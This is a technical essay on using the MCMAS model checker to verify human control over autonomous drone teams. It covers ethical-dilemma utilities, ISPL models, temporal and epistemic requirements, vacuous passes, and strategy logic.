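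The utilitarian rule never has this problem, because any finite list of utilities has a highest value, although two actions can tie for it. If at least one action has a utility of zero or more, the best action does too, so do-no-harm permits whatever the utilitarian rule permits. But do-no-harm also permits every other harmless action, and it permits nothing when every action is harmful. A designer could therefore combine the rules, so that the system calls a person when W is empty under do-no-harm and takes the utilitarian choice if nobody answers.

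The utilitarian rule uses only the order of the numbers and the do-no-harm rule uses only their sign, so replacing −10 with −1,000 changes nothing. This makes the engineer's job easier, because it is simpler to agree that harming a crowd is worse than harming an aircraft than to agree on how much worse. Order and sign are no longer enough when the outcome depends on chance, such as whether a commander answers in time.

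### The hangar or the car park

D4.4 combines an ethical choice with a question of authority. The drone is going to crash and can reach only the team's hangar, which holds aircraft and equipment, or a car park full of vehicles. All the numbers that follow are invented.

The drone's software rates the hangar −3 and the car park −5, so under the utilitarian rule it would crash the drone into the hangar. The silver commander also rates the car park −5, but she rates the hangar −8 because she knows that the team's only medical supplies went in there this morning, so she would choose the car park. Both apply the same rule, and they disagree only because the delivery isn't in the drone's database. If somebody had entered it, the software would also have rated the hangar −8, and there would have been no conflict.

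The drone can also have information that the commander lacks. Suppose its camera shows a family walking back to their car, which would lower the car park's value to −9. The commander can't see them and still orders the drone to the car park, although the hangar, at −8, is now slightly better. It would help if the drone sent her the picture with its request.

A rating of −8 might have a different cause. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn mention "personal factors" that the agent may not know about, and a commander could care more about her own team's equipment than about strangers' cars. More information would not resolve that disagreement, and giving her the final word would let the team pass its loss on to the public. The engineer can't tell from the number alone which kind of disagreement it is, so he has to ask the commander what she knows, add it to the software's ranking, and see whether the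 conflict goes away.

Should the commander or the drone have the final word? Suppose the supplies are in the hangar and no one is in the car park, so the true ratings are −8 and −5. The commander answers in time 70% of the time. If the drone waits and no answer comes, it loses the chance to steer and falls somewhere worse, rated −11.

| Final word | She answers in time | She doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
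| The drone | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| The commander, with no time limit | −5 | −11 | −6.8 |
| The commander, with a time limit; default hangar | −5 | −8 | −5.9 |
| The commander, with a time limit; default car park | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Letting the commander decide without a time limit is better than letting the drone decide only if she answers soon enough in more than half of cases. If she has a time limit and the drone acts on its own choice when she misses it, the result is never worse than if the drone decided alone, as long as her answers are good. The limit must leave the drone enough time to steer. If the drone will hit the ground in twelve seconds and needs five to reach either site, she has at most seven seconds, including the time messages take to travel.

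The car park looks like the best default only because the example assumes that the supplies are in the hangar. The designers have to choose a default before they know whether that is true. On a day when the hangar holds nothing special, its true rating is −3, so if the commander is silent, defaulting to the car park gives −5 instead of −3. With these numbers, the car park is the better default if the hangar holds something critical on more than 40% of days.

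Abeywickrama and Ramchurn chose the car park by requiring that the drone not crash into the hangar without the silver commander's authorisation. This protects what only the commander knows about, but puts people who have no say at risk. Their formal requirement also has her authorise or reject the crash at the next step. It doesn't cover the case where she doesn't respond, which may well happen if she is on the radio to someone else.

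### Who chose the numbers

The tuple makes an argument about a crash precise, but an engineer has to settle most of that argument first. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn accept that whoever sets the utilities can be biased. They reply that the engineer only draws comparisons from existing safety regulations or codes of conduct, such as the humanitarian code for drone operators. That should rule out perverse rankings, such as one that puts a vehicle above a person. It helps less with D4.4, because a general code is unlikely to rank one team's hangar against one town's car park. They also write a separate list of utilities for each ethical rule, and the method doesn't require the same crash to get the same number in both lists. An engineer who dislikes a verdict could change the number until the verdict changes. A reviewer would therefore need the reason for each number as well as the number.

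The engineer must also know in advance every situation the drone can meet. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge this and suggest that learning methods might help when the consequences are unknown, but the model checker they use can't verify learned models.

Giving each action a single consequence causes trouble when the outcome is uncertain. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn note that the aircraft above the stadium might survive the collision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the collision brings it down one time in twenty, at −100, and otherwise does no harm. On average the climb rates −5, which is better than −10 for the crowd. If the engineer enters the worst case instead, the climb rates −100 and the drone falls on the crowd. The tuple has room for only one of these figures, and a reader can't tell whether it is an average or a worst case, so one consequence doesn't seem to be enough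 for the stadium. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn accept that actions usually have several consequences, but say their own scenarios can manage with one. They say the approach could be extended, though their tool currently allows only one consequence per action.

The format adapts an earlier one by the philosopher Bentzen but leaves out causes and intentions. Without them, it can't represent the common view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

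The most important limitation for checking human control is that the tuple doesn't cover control dilemmas. In D4.1, the engineer writes the drone's right to refuse as a priority rule directly into the program that describes how each member's state changes, and nobody compares utilities. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn present this as a deliberate use of the modelling language, which lets one member's next state depend on what the others do. They also name an approach based on obligations and permissions as future work, and suggest building it from a list of the actions allowed in each state. The rule for D4.1 is already such a list. A priority rule is acceptable because it is quick and predictable, but no part of the formal case records why the drone's claim should win.

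Putting D4.1 in the same terms as the other dilemmas supplies the missing reason. The drone's sensors report an intruder, and its software can grant or refuse manual control. Suppose that granting control rates −9 and refusing rates −2 if the intruder is real, and that granting rates 0 and refusing rates −7 if it is a false alarm and a casualty lies below. Let r be the probability that the intruder is real. On average, granting control rates −9r and refusing rates −2r − 7(1 − r), and the two are equal when r is one half. With these invented numbers, always refusing is the better rule if more than half of the drone's alarms are real. A team can check whether they are by counting real and false alarms on test flights.

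## Modelling the team and stating its requirements

Suppose the alarm count supports the rule in D4.1, so the drone will refuse manual control whenever it is avoiding danger or low on battery. To check such a rule, an engineer must describe the drone, the commander and their surroundings precisely enough for a program to work out every possible next step. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* does this with MCMAS, an open-source model checker from Imperial College London. MCMAS models are called interpreted systems.

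### The parts of an interpreted system

An interpreted system describes each member i of the team by four things, which the tool's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*, defines:

- The local states, Lᵢ, are the situations the member can be in, such as "low on battery". They are private, so no other member can read them.
- The actions, Actᵢ, are what the member can do. Every other member sees them.
- The protocol, Pᵢ, lists the actions available in each local state. Where it lists several, the model leaves the choice open and the checker tries them all.
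- The evolution function, tᵢ, gives the member's next local state, which depends on the current one and on what everybody does in this step.

In symbols, with n members and an environment E, the evolution function is

tᵢ : Lᵢ × Act₁ × … × Actₙ × Act_E → Lᵢ.

The environment is an extra agent that represents whatever the members share, such as the weather or a radio link. It has its own states, actions, protocol and evolution function. The engineer can let chosen members read some of its variables, but members can't change them.

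A global state is the list of all members' local states. At each step, all members act at once, and their combined actions form a joint action. Each member's evolution function uses the joint action to determine that member's next local state, and these local states make up the next global state. The engineer also has to specify the possible starting states and define the named facts that requirements will mention, such as "the commander is flying by hand".

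States are private and actions are public, so the commander's part of the model can't read whether the drone is in an emergency. It can only react to an action that the drone performs in emergencies.

### One commander and one drone

A small model of D4.1 needs a drone, a bronze commander and an environment. The drone is ready, in an emergency or low on battery, and its only action in each state is to send the matching signal, "ok", "danger" or "battery". At every step the environment picks one of three events: the air is clear, an intruder is close, or the battery runs low. The drone then moves to the matching state, except that once its battery is low it stays low, because the model doesn't include charging.

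A single state for "low" is crude, but *Verifying autonomous systems* gives a reason for this sort of simplification. The part of a system that makes high-level decisions rarely uses exact sensor values and usually waits for an alert that a value has crossed a threshold. The same article recommends checking an agent in an unrestricted environment and adding assumptions about the world afterwards, so here an intruder may appear at any step.

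The commander is watching the video, asking for control, or flying by hand ("manual"). While watching, she can keep watching or ask for control. While asking, she can only wait. While flying, she can steer or release the controls.

| Drone and commander now | Drone next | Commander next | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, watching | Ready, emergency or low | Watching or asking | 6 |
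| Ready, asking | Ready, emergency or low | Manual | 3 |
| Ready, manual | Ready, emergency or low | Manual or watching | 6 |
| Emergency, watching | Ready, emergency or low | Watching or asking | 6 |
| Emergency, asking | Ready, emergency or low | Asking | 3 |
| Emergency, manual | Ready, emergency or low | Manual or watching | 6 |
| Low, watching | Low | Watching or asking | 2 |
| Low, asking | Low | Asking | 1 |
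| Low, manual | Low | Manual or watching | 2 |

In each row, any outcome for the drone can occur with any outcome for the commander, which gives 35 transitions between nine global states. The system starts in "ready, watching" and can reach all nine.

MCMAS reads models in a language called ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language). The commander looks like this:

```
Agent Commander
  Vars:
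    state : {watching, asking, manual};
  end Vars
  Actions = {watch, request, wait, steer, release};
  Protocol:
    state=watching : {watch, request};
    state=asking   : {wait};
    state=manual   : {steer, release};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    state=asking   if state=watching and Action=request;
    state=manual   if state=asking and Drone.Action=ok;   -- the guard
    state=watching if state=manual and Action=release;
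  end Evolution
end Agent
```

The guard is the middle line of the evolution function. It turns a request into manual control only if the drone is signalling "ok" at that moment. No line describes a refusal. When no line applies, MCMAS leaves the local state unchanged, so a commander whose request fails keeps asking.

The guard would not work in her protocol, which can depend only on her own state and any environment variables she can read. Putting it there would also change its meaning, because a protocol that blocked the request would stop her from asking at all. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also put their guard in the commander's evolution function, where it checks whether the drone is performing any action from its emergency or low-battery states. They describe the drone as deciding whether to accept a request, but in the model the commander's own evolution function stops her from proceeding.

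The ISPL code for the commander would look the same if a planning program replaced her. An advantage is that the checker tries every action she has in every state, so the results don't depend on her being sensible and cover even a commander who always asks at the worst moment. But they cover only the actions listed for her. In the model, she can't take over the wrong drone or forget that she is flying one, and she responds to a signal in the same step in which the drone sends it.

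### Five operators

Requirements are temporal formulas about the paths through the model. A path from a global state w is an endless sequence of global states that starts at w and follows the transitions. The letter φ stands for any fact or formula.

| Formula | In words | True at w if |
|---|---|---|
| AX φ | Next, whatever happens, φ | φ is true in every state one step after w |
| AG φ | Always φ | φ is true in every state of every path from w |
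| AF φ | Sooner or later, whatever happens, φ | every path from w contains a state where φ is true |
| EF φ | Possibly, at some point, φ | at least one path from w contains a state where φ is true |
| K(i, φ) | Member i knows φ | φ is true in every reachable state where i's local state is the same as in w |

The usual signs connect the facts: → for "if … then", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or".

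AF sets no deadline, so it can't express a rule such as "within two seconds". For that, the engineer has to decide how long a step lasts. If a step is half a second, two seconds is four steps, and the requirement is

AX(manual ∨ AX(manual ∨ AX(manual ∨ AX manual))).

### Three requirements that sound alike

An engineer who wants to guarantee the commander's control could write any of these:

| Requirement | Formula | In the small model |
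|---|---|---|
| Every request is followed by permission | AG(asking → AX manual) | Fails: in an emergency she is still asking one step later |
| Permission is given only when it is safe | AG((¬manual ∧ ¬ready) → AX ¬manual) | Holds |
| The commander can always regain control | AG EF manual | Fails: once the battery is low, nobody who lacks control can get it |

A drone that granted every request, even with another aircraft beside it, would meet the requirements about permission after every request and about regaining control, but not the one about safety. A drone that always refused would meet the safety requirement but fail the other two.

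The safety requirement therefore needs a companion, which the small model also satisfies:

AG((asking ∧ ready) → AX manual).

This means that she gets control *if* it is safe, whereas the safety requirement means that she gets it *only if* it is safe. A NASA standard for crewed spacecraft contains a requirement of the "if" kind. The crew must be able to override higher-level automation when the switch to manual control won't cause a catastrophic event. Designers must therefore provide control in the safe cases, but the requirement does not cover the unsafe ones. Another NASA requirement gives the crew manual control of the spacecraft's flight path and attitude, except during the atmospheric part of the ascent when structural and thermal margins cancel out the benefit of manual control. This exception is easier to turn into a formula than the first, because "ascent" is a phase of flight that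 a model can represent, while "catastrophic" still needs a definition.

Because of timing, the safety requirement cannot be simplified to AG(manual → ready). Suppose the drone is ready and the commander is asking for manual control. The drone signals "ok", which lets her request through, and in the same step the environment produces an intruder. The next state is "emergency, manual", so the commander receives the controls during an emergency even though the guard worked as designed. The published model may have the same gap, since one of its requirements has the drone enter its emergency state one step *after* it detects an intruder.

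The third requirement becomes true if the engineer excludes low-battery states and writes AG(¬low → EF manual). From any state where the battery isn't low, there is a path on which the intruder leaves, the commander asks for control, and the drone accepts. EF requires only one such path, so the formula is true even though the commander can't make the intruder leave. Checking whether she has a plan that secures control whatever the others do requires a different kind of formula.

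A stronger requirement would be AG(asking → AF manual), under which every request eventually succeeds. It fails for the same reason as the three-state design, which is that an intruder may never leave. The usual remedy is a fairness condition, which limits the checker to paths on which a given fact is true infinitely often. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use two, which require their first team's drones to keep returning to moving towards a task. If the small model has to keep returning to "ready", the requirement holds. However, a drone with a low battery is never ready again, so the condition also discards every path on which the battery runs low, one of the two situations the guard was for. It would be better to assume only that no emergency lasts forever, and to require AG(asking → AF(manual ∨ low)), which means that she eventually gets control unless the battery runs low first.

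### The published requirements

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn write two requirements for manual control and four for the crash into the hangar or the car park (D4.4). With shorter names for the facts, they are:

| Number | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | AG(request → AX allowed) | If bronze asks for manual control, she has permission in the next step |
| 12 | AG(allowed → AX manual) | If she has permission, she is flying in the next step |
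| 13 | AG(considering hangar → AX asks silver) | If the drone considers crashing into the hangar, it next asks silver for authority |
| 14 | AG(asks silver → AX(authorised ∨ rejected)) | If it asks, silver next authorises or rejects the crash |
| 15 | AG(authorised → AX hangar) | If she authorises it, the drone next crashes into the hangar |
| 16 | AG(rejected → AX car park) | If she rejects it, the drone next crashes into the car park |

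As written, formulas 11 and 12 do not restrict manual control to times when the drone is neither in an emergency nor low on battery, although the article says they do. Neither formula refers to the drone's state, and together they require that the commander get control two steps after every request. A drone that granted every request would therefore satisfy both formulas, while one that obeyed the guard would violate formula 11 as soon as the commander asked for control during an emergency.

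The definitions of the facts might rescue them. If "request" is true only when the commander asks *and* the drone is safe, formula 11 becomes the "if" requirement from the small model. But even then an "only if" requirement is missing, and a reader has to look up the definition of one word to find out what the team has promised. Formula 12 would also still require the handover when an intruder arrives between permission and control. It would be clearer to name the drone's state in the formula:

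AG((¬manual ∧ (emergency ∨ low)) → AX ¬manual).

The crash requirements are better because they describe a complete exchange, in which the drone asks, silver answers, and the drone does what she decided. Formula 14 is really a requirement on silver, and a model in which she can stay silent would fail it.

But all four begin with the drone following the procedure. They don't rule out a drone that drops onto the hangar from some other state without ever considering the choice. The article's explanation is that silver's authority must come first, which needs something like

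AG((¬authorised ∧ ¬hangar) → AX ¬hangar),

where "authorised" means that silver has just approved the crash and "hangar" means that the drone has crashed there. Every crash into the hangar must then follow directly from her approval.

Formula 15, by contrast, is too strict. Once silver has authorised the crash, the drone must hit the hangar in the next step. It can't change course, even if somebody walks out of the door, and silver can't withdraw her decision. This hardly matters if the exchange takes a fraction of a second, but with several seconds left, the engineer would want the formula to let the drone or silver call off the crash.

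### What the commander knows

Two further requirements use the knowledge operator. As printed, with the same shorter names, formula 25 is

AG(request → K(bronze commander, allowed)).

Whenever the commander asks for manual control, she knows that she is allowed to have it. The article explains the formula differently: whenever the drone is in its emergency state, the commander knows that she cannot request manual control. In symbols, that explanation would be closer to

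AG(emergency → K(bronze commander, ¬allowed)).

At least one online copy of the article is missing logical symbols, including the arrows, so formula 25 may also be missing a "not". Restoring it would correct what the commander is supposed to know, but the formula would still apply when she makes a request, while the explanation is about emergencies.

There is a more basic problem. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe the manual control request as one of the commander's local states. If "allowed" is another, she can't be in both at once. While she is asking, her own state alone rules out her already having permission, so the version with "not" is true whatever the drone is doing. The version without it is false whenever she makes a request, because in this logic nobody can know something that isn't true, so neither version would show that she knows about the emergency.

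The formula AG(emergency → K(Commander, emergency)) tests that directly in the small model, and it fails. The drone's "danger" signal is public, but K depends only on the commander's local state. None of her three states records the signal, so she cannot distinguish "emergency, watching" from "ready, watching".

There are two obvious repairs, with different results. The engineer can move the emergency into an environment variable that the commander can read. She then knows about every emergency immediately, but only because the engineer has assumed it. Or the engineer can give her a second variable, "screen", which stores the drone's latest signal and so is one step behind. When it shows "battery", she knows that the battery is low, because a low battery never recovers. When it shows "danger", the intruder may already have gone, and when it shows "ok", one may just have arrived. So she never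 knows that there is an emergency now. The second model is probably closer to a real ground station, and the requirement still fails in it.

Formula 26 has the same condition as formula 25 but a stronger requirement. The fact must be common knowledge in the whole collective, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In the small model, the only facts that are common knowledge between drone and commander are those true in all nine states. An emergency could become common knowledge between them if both could read it directly from the environment. For the published group, the other team's commanders and drone would also have to be able to read it.

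Messages are a poor substitute because they can never create common knowledge over a link that may lose them, as Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in the 1980s. The sender of the last message can't be sure it arrived. The other team's planning agent also doesn't seem to need to know that everybody knows about one drone's emergency. For manual control, it should be enough that the drone's own commander finds out quickly.

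### If not everyone sees everything at once

All of this relies on the rule that every member sees every action immediately. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn raise the question of how realistic that is, and say they use the feature only where they need to coordinate members. But D4.1 is one of those places, because their guard depends on the commander's side reacting to the drone's action in the same step.

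A one-step delay can make the guard fail. Suppose the commander's software checks the screen, so that the guard is "screen=ok" instead of "Drone.Action=ok". The drone is ready, and the commander makes a request just as an intruder appears. One step later, the drone is in an emergency, but the screen still shows "ok". The guard allows the request, and the commander gets control of a drone that has been signalling danger for one step. This model therefore violates the requirement that permission is given only when it is safe, which the original model satisfied.

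Moving the guard to the drone solves part of the problem, because the drone can read its own state without delay and only the request arrives late. The small model can't represent this properly, since it records that somebody is flying by hand only in the commander's state. A better model gives the drone its own record of who is flying and lets the two records change at different times. The engineer can then search for mismatches between them, which can't occur in the simpler model. To represent longer delays, the engineer can store several past signals and let the commander's side read only the oldest. Each extra step of delay can triple the number of states, because the additional stored signal can be any of three.

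The MCMAS manual has a ready-made pattern for modelling a lost link. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may drop messages but can't alter them. The environment represents the channel, and at each step it opens either direction, both or neither. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver repeats the acknowledgement once it has the bit.

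The manual checks two requirements on this example, and both carry over to a commander who sends a request to a drone. The first is that a sender who has received an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit, and it holds however bad the channel is. The second is that the sender will eventually know that the receiver knows the bit. It holds only under a fairness condition that the channel keeps opening in both directions, because otherwise the environment could block every message forever. A commander can therefore trust a confirmation on her screen, at least in the model, but it is guaranteed to arrive only if we assume the radio meets this condition.

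The published requirements for a communication dropout (D1) rely even more heavily on instant observation. Under the first, if one drone loses contact, silver orders the team's other drone to stop in the next step. A real drone that has lost its link can't report the loss, so silver learns of it only after enough expected messages have failed to arrive. In ISPL, a counter can represent this by going up by one for each missed message, returning to zero when a message gets through, and raising the alarm at, say, five. The requirement then has to start from the alarm, and the engineer has to ask separately what the drones may do to each other during the five steps before it.

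Lost links also combine with other trouble. *Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) used MCMAS to check the decisions of a crewless vessel that may face lost communication, collision risks, malfunctions and a limited energy supply, and allowed for several uncertainties at once. For the drone team, the combination to include is a link that fails while the commander is flying by hand. In the small model she would stay in "manual" indefinitely, steering a drone that no longer receives her commands. With a separate record on the drone, the engineer can require that it takes back control after a stated number of missed messages:

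AG((drone under manual control ∧ alarm) → AX drone flying itself).

The "alarm" here has to come from the drone's own counter, since silver's is at the other end of the broken link.

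## Running the check and reading the result

Given a model and a list of requirements, the checker runs automatically, though a person can do the same work by hand for a model with nine states. For example, the requirement AG(manual → ready) means that the commander never flies the drone manually unless it is ready. The checker collects the states that break this requirement, then keeps adding states that can lead to a collected state in one step until there are no more to add.

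| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Emergency, manual; low, manual | They break the requirement |
| 1 | Ready, asking; ready, manual | One step can lead to a bad state |
| 2 | Ready, watching; emergency, watching; emergency, asking | One step can lead to "ready, asking" |
| 3 | None | From "low, watching" and "low, asking" the team can reach only those same two states |

The team starts in "ready, watching". That state is in the set, so the requirement fails. It was added in round 2, which means a bad state is two steps away. Following those steps forwards gives a counterexample, the familiar run in which an intruder arrives just as the commander takes over. If the starting state had stayed outside the set, no run of any length could have reached a bad state. The search can therefore settle a question about endless runs, even though it must end because there are only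 nine states to add.

When one operator is nested inside another, the checker evaluates the inner one first. For AG EF manual ("the commander can always regain control"), it searches backwards from the three "manual" states to find the states where EF manual is true. The search finds every state except "low, watching" and "low, asking". Those two are therefore the bad states for AG, and a second backward search from them reaches the start, so the requirement fails.

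*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes the tool's algorithms, which treat knowledge in a similar way. To find the states where the commander knows about an emergency, the checker takes every state without an emergency and adds every state that looks the same to her as one of those. She knows about an emergency only in the remaining states. In the small model no states remain, so she never knows about an emergency.

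### Searching 10³⁸ states

Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, a problem known as state explosion. Three independent copies of the small model together have 729 states. A checker that listed states one by one would soon run out of time and memory.

MCMAS stores a description of each set instead of listing its states. The two bad states in the table, for example, are the states where "manual" is true and "ready" is false. That description stays the same length if the engineer adds a second drone, although it then covers many more states. The tool stores such descriptions as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which branches with the same outcome merge. In an example with three variables, Lomuscio and colleagues reduce a tree of 15 nodes to five. Each round of the search works on whole diagrams and may add billions of states in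 one operation.

How well this works depends on how regular the model is and on the order of the questions. In tests by Lomuscio and colleagues, checking a card game with 129 yes-or-no variables took almost five hours. A puzzle in which 250 diners try to learn whether one of them paid, without learning who, needed 2,253 variables but took only 51 minutes. A horse-racing puzzle took less than a tenth as long with 40 horses as with 35, because the larger model was more regular.

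*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* reports a run on the full model of the two drone teams. With 11 agents and 31 formulas, the model had about 7.0 × 10³⁸ reachable states, and the run took 9.521 seconds. At a billion states a second, examining them individually would take about 2 × 10²² years.

This result shows that the design can be searched, and quickly enough for an engineer to repeat the check after every change. But the number of states is a poor measure of how realistic the model is. An unused counter with a thousand values would multiply the number of states by a thousand without adding anything about drones or people. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also contrast their run time with that of checkers such as SMV and Spin, but they rely on an earlier study and don't report running those tools on their own model. Lomuscio and colleagues claim only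 that MCMAS performs broadly in line with NuSMV, a successor to SMV.

The study involved no users or real drones. The engineer who used the tool also decided from its output whether the model had resolved each dilemma correctly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn accept that this may not be the best solution and that the method needs a stronger measure.

### The commander who refused

The article shows one counterexample in detail, from D4.4, in which a failing drone must ask the silver commander before it crashes into the team's hangar. MCMAS found that a formula about her authorisation failed, and the run showed that it failed because she had rejected the request.

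Her refusal doesn't break any of the four crash requirements printed in the article. Formula 13 only makes the drone ask, formula 14 accepts either answer, formula 15 applies only after she authorises the crash, and formula 16 sends the drone to the car park if she refuses. The formula that failed was presumably stricter, something like

AG(asks silver → AX authorised).

If so, the fault is in the requirement. A person with authority over a decision must be able to say no, and a design could pass this formula only by taking that power away from her. The engineer should leave the team as it is and write a requirement that protects the refusal:

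AG(asks silver → (EX authorised ∧ EX rejected)).

EX means "in at least one possible next state", so whenever the drone asks, she can either approve or reject. Formula 16 should stay, along with the rule that the drone never hits the hangar without her approval, so that her refusal is effective. If someone later deletes "reject" from her list of actions, the new formula will fail, and the counterexample will lead to a state where she can only approve. If the model also lets her stay silent, the engineer needs another formula for what the drone does then.

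Other counterexamples do reveal a fault in the agent. Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite's software would always eventually return it to its path under suitable conditions. The failed proof led them to several bugs. In one, a request to move to a new position arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the software tried to send the satellite to two places at once. No sensible requirement would allow that, so the program had to change.

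### Passes that prove little

When a requirement that something *always* holds passes, the engineer gets no run to inspect, unlike when the check produces a counterexample. Suppose a typing error leaves "request" out of the commander's protocol, so she can never ask for control. The requirement that she gets control whenever she asks at a safe moment, AG((asking ∧ ready) → AX manual), then passes vacuously, because its "if" part never happens. A drone that never gives permission would pass formula 12 in the same way, since that formula applies only once she has permission.

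In the 1990s, engineers at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa found that typically a fifth of requirements passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Purandare and Somenzi (2002) note that the problem may lie in the model, its environment, the formula, or a combination of these.

The simplest test is whether the condition can occur at all, written here as EF(asking ∧ ready). If it can't, the pass was vacuous. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide to a commercial verification tool, describes an automatic version. The tool adds a statement that is always false to the end of each rule, and if the rule still passes, no input ever reached the end.

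Purandare and Somenzi use a broader definition, under which a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could change arbitrarily without affecting the result. An engineer can look for such parts by changing the formula and running the check again. Here are three changes to the small model's main safety requirement, AG((¬manual ∧ ¬ready) → AX ¬manual):

| Change | Result | What the engineer learns |
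|---|---|---|
| Replace "AX ¬manual" with "false" | Fails | The condition does occur |
| Remove "¬manual" | Fails | A commander who is already flying can keep control when an intruder appears |
| Remove "¬ready" | Fails | A commander can get control when the drone is ready |

All three changes turn the pass into a failure, so each part of the requirement matters.

Some requirements are vacuous regardless of the model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* identifies them by looking for a simpler formula with the same meaning. For example, if an engineer requires that every request succeed and also that every request made in good weather succeed, the second requirement adds nothing, and the engineer may have meant to write something else.

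These tests can't find a requirement that nobody wrote. Certora warns that its vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage and refers readers to mutation testing, in which the engineer deliberately adds a fault to the design and repeats the check. If the engineer deletes the guard from the small model, so that the drone grants every request, the safety requirement fails, as it should. Formulas 11 and 12 would still pass, which confirms that they don't test the guard.

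A fairness condition can also produce a misleading pass, because the checker ignores every run that violates it. In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's model, for example, both of the larger team's drones must keep returning to their tasks, which a permanently crashed drone can't do. Unless the model puts crashed drones back into service, the condition excludes every run in which one of them crashes, so the requirements about where it should crash pass without a real test.

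To find out whether a condition is too strong, the engineer can keep it on and check whether the event in question is still possible. In the small model, EF low fails if the condition forces the drone to keep returning to "ready". The engineer should also turn the condition off, check the requirement again, and show any counterexample to somebody who flies drones. If that person thinks the counterexample could happen, the condition is too strong.

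A failure that the model can't represent is harder to find, because the engineer can't write a formula about it. The small model has no radio link, so it can't show the link breaking while the commander is flying by hand. To find such gaps, the engineer needs evidence from outside the model, for example by trying to replay accident reports and flight logs in it, one step at a time. The first step that the model doesn't allow is an event it leaves out. The engineer can then add that event and check every requirement again. This test only works for failures that somebody has recorded or imagined.

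An arithmetic error in the model can also hide a failure. Suppose a counter for missed messages ranges from 0 to 5 and raises the alarm at 5, but the engineer forgets to stop it there. When a sixth message goes missing, MCMAS replaces the excess value with one inside the range, which could switch the alarm off. MCMAS can search for such overflows. Its algorithms also assume that every state has a next step, and it can search for states without one. It runs these searches only if the engineer turns them on.

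### Who can use the explanation

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also use counterexamples and simulation to explain why the model allows or refuses an action. In a simulation, the engineer picks a starting state and then chooses each next state from the possible ones. When the drone reaches an ethical dilemma, the display lists the permitted actions, the forbidden actions with reasons, and the ethical rule that applied. When the model refuses a request for manual control, the display gives the reason.

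These reasons come from extra states that the engineer adds to the model and that don't affect anyone's behaviour. The simulation can therefore show which rule applied after an unexpected series of events, but not whether the rule was good. It also follows only the run that the engineer chose, so a reassuring simulation is much weaker evidence than a completed search.

Both kinds of explanation are for the engineer. MCMAS draws a counterexample as a graph in which every arrow is labelled with a joint action, which consists of 11 actions when there are 11 agents. The engineer can hide irrelevant team members, but a bronze commander whose request has just failed has no time to study even the simplified graph. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that natural-language answers to "why" questions would serve end users better.

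A 2019 survey by Miller of more than 250 publications found that people want explanations of why one thing happened instead of another. A single counterexample doesn't provide that. The commander may want to know why the drone refused her now when it agreed a minute ago. An engineer could answer by finding two runs that differ only in whether an intruding aircraft arrives, and then make the drone's display show "refused: aircraft close" whenever that difference is the cause.

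### Checking the program

A design can pass every test above and still differ from the software on the aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check the agent's program itself. For programs that run on Java, the checker explores every possible execution by using a modified version of the software that executes them. If a sensor might or might not report a survivor, the checker follows both possibilities. This method can find a mistake in how a programmer wrote the guard on manual control, which a check of the design can't.

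Omitting a separate model removes one source of error but typically makes the check much slower. The number of states also grows quickly because the checker tries all combinations of inputs. Dennis and colleagues limit this growth by checking one agent at a time and combining the results through logical proof.

The result covers what the agent believes and decides, not what happens around it. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. The robot may leave an area only if it believes that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a person under the rubble and it leaves, the program has still met the requirement.

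If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, we get the stronger result that either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. Because this assumption is explicit, a rescue worker can dispute it. Dennis and colleagues argue that when engineers model the whole environment instead, such assumptions can be so deep in the model that even its builders may not notice them.

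For human control, the main gap in a check of the drone's program is how it represents the commander. It treats her requests as inputs that may arrive at any moment, so it can establish that the program always grants or refuses them according to the rule. But it doesn't describe what she sees, so it can't detect that her screen shows "ok" while the drone is avoiding an aircraft. A design model that includes both team members can detect this. Fisher and colleagues point out that aircraft safety arguments usually assume that a pilot with suitable information and capabilities will act safely, and rarely analyse the pilot's choices any further.

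It would make sense for the drone team to check the design first, while the rules are still easy to change, and then check the part of the program that grants or refuses control. The team can also use counterexamples from the design check to test the finished system. In the run at the start of this section, an intruder appeared just as the commander took over. The team can recreate that moment in a flight simulator and see what the software does.

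## Checking whether the person has a strategy that works

In the small model of one commander and one drone, the requirement AG(¬low → EF manual) holds even though the commander can't make an intruder leave. EF only shows that she could get control if everything else, including other aircraft, cooperated. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) calls this "collaborative possibility" and contrasts it with "adversarial possibility", where one member can secure the result no matter what the others do. Adversarial possibility is closer to what people usually mean by having control.

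Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the stronger requirement. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the members of group A have a strategy that guarantees a result whatever everyone else does. It goes in front of X, F or G, where the earlier formulas had the path quantifier A or E. So ⟨⟨commander⟩⟩F manual means that the commander has a strategy that eventually gives her manual control, whatever the drone and its surroundings do.

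### The game behind the operator

ATL treats the model as a game. A concurrent game structure lists the players, the states, the facts true in each state, the moves each player has there, and the next state for every combination of moves. An interpreted system already contains all of this, with the environment as one more player. One side chooses the moves for every player in the group A, and the other chooses all the remaining moves.

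- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true in a state if the members of A have moves that make φ true in the next state, whatever moves the others choose.
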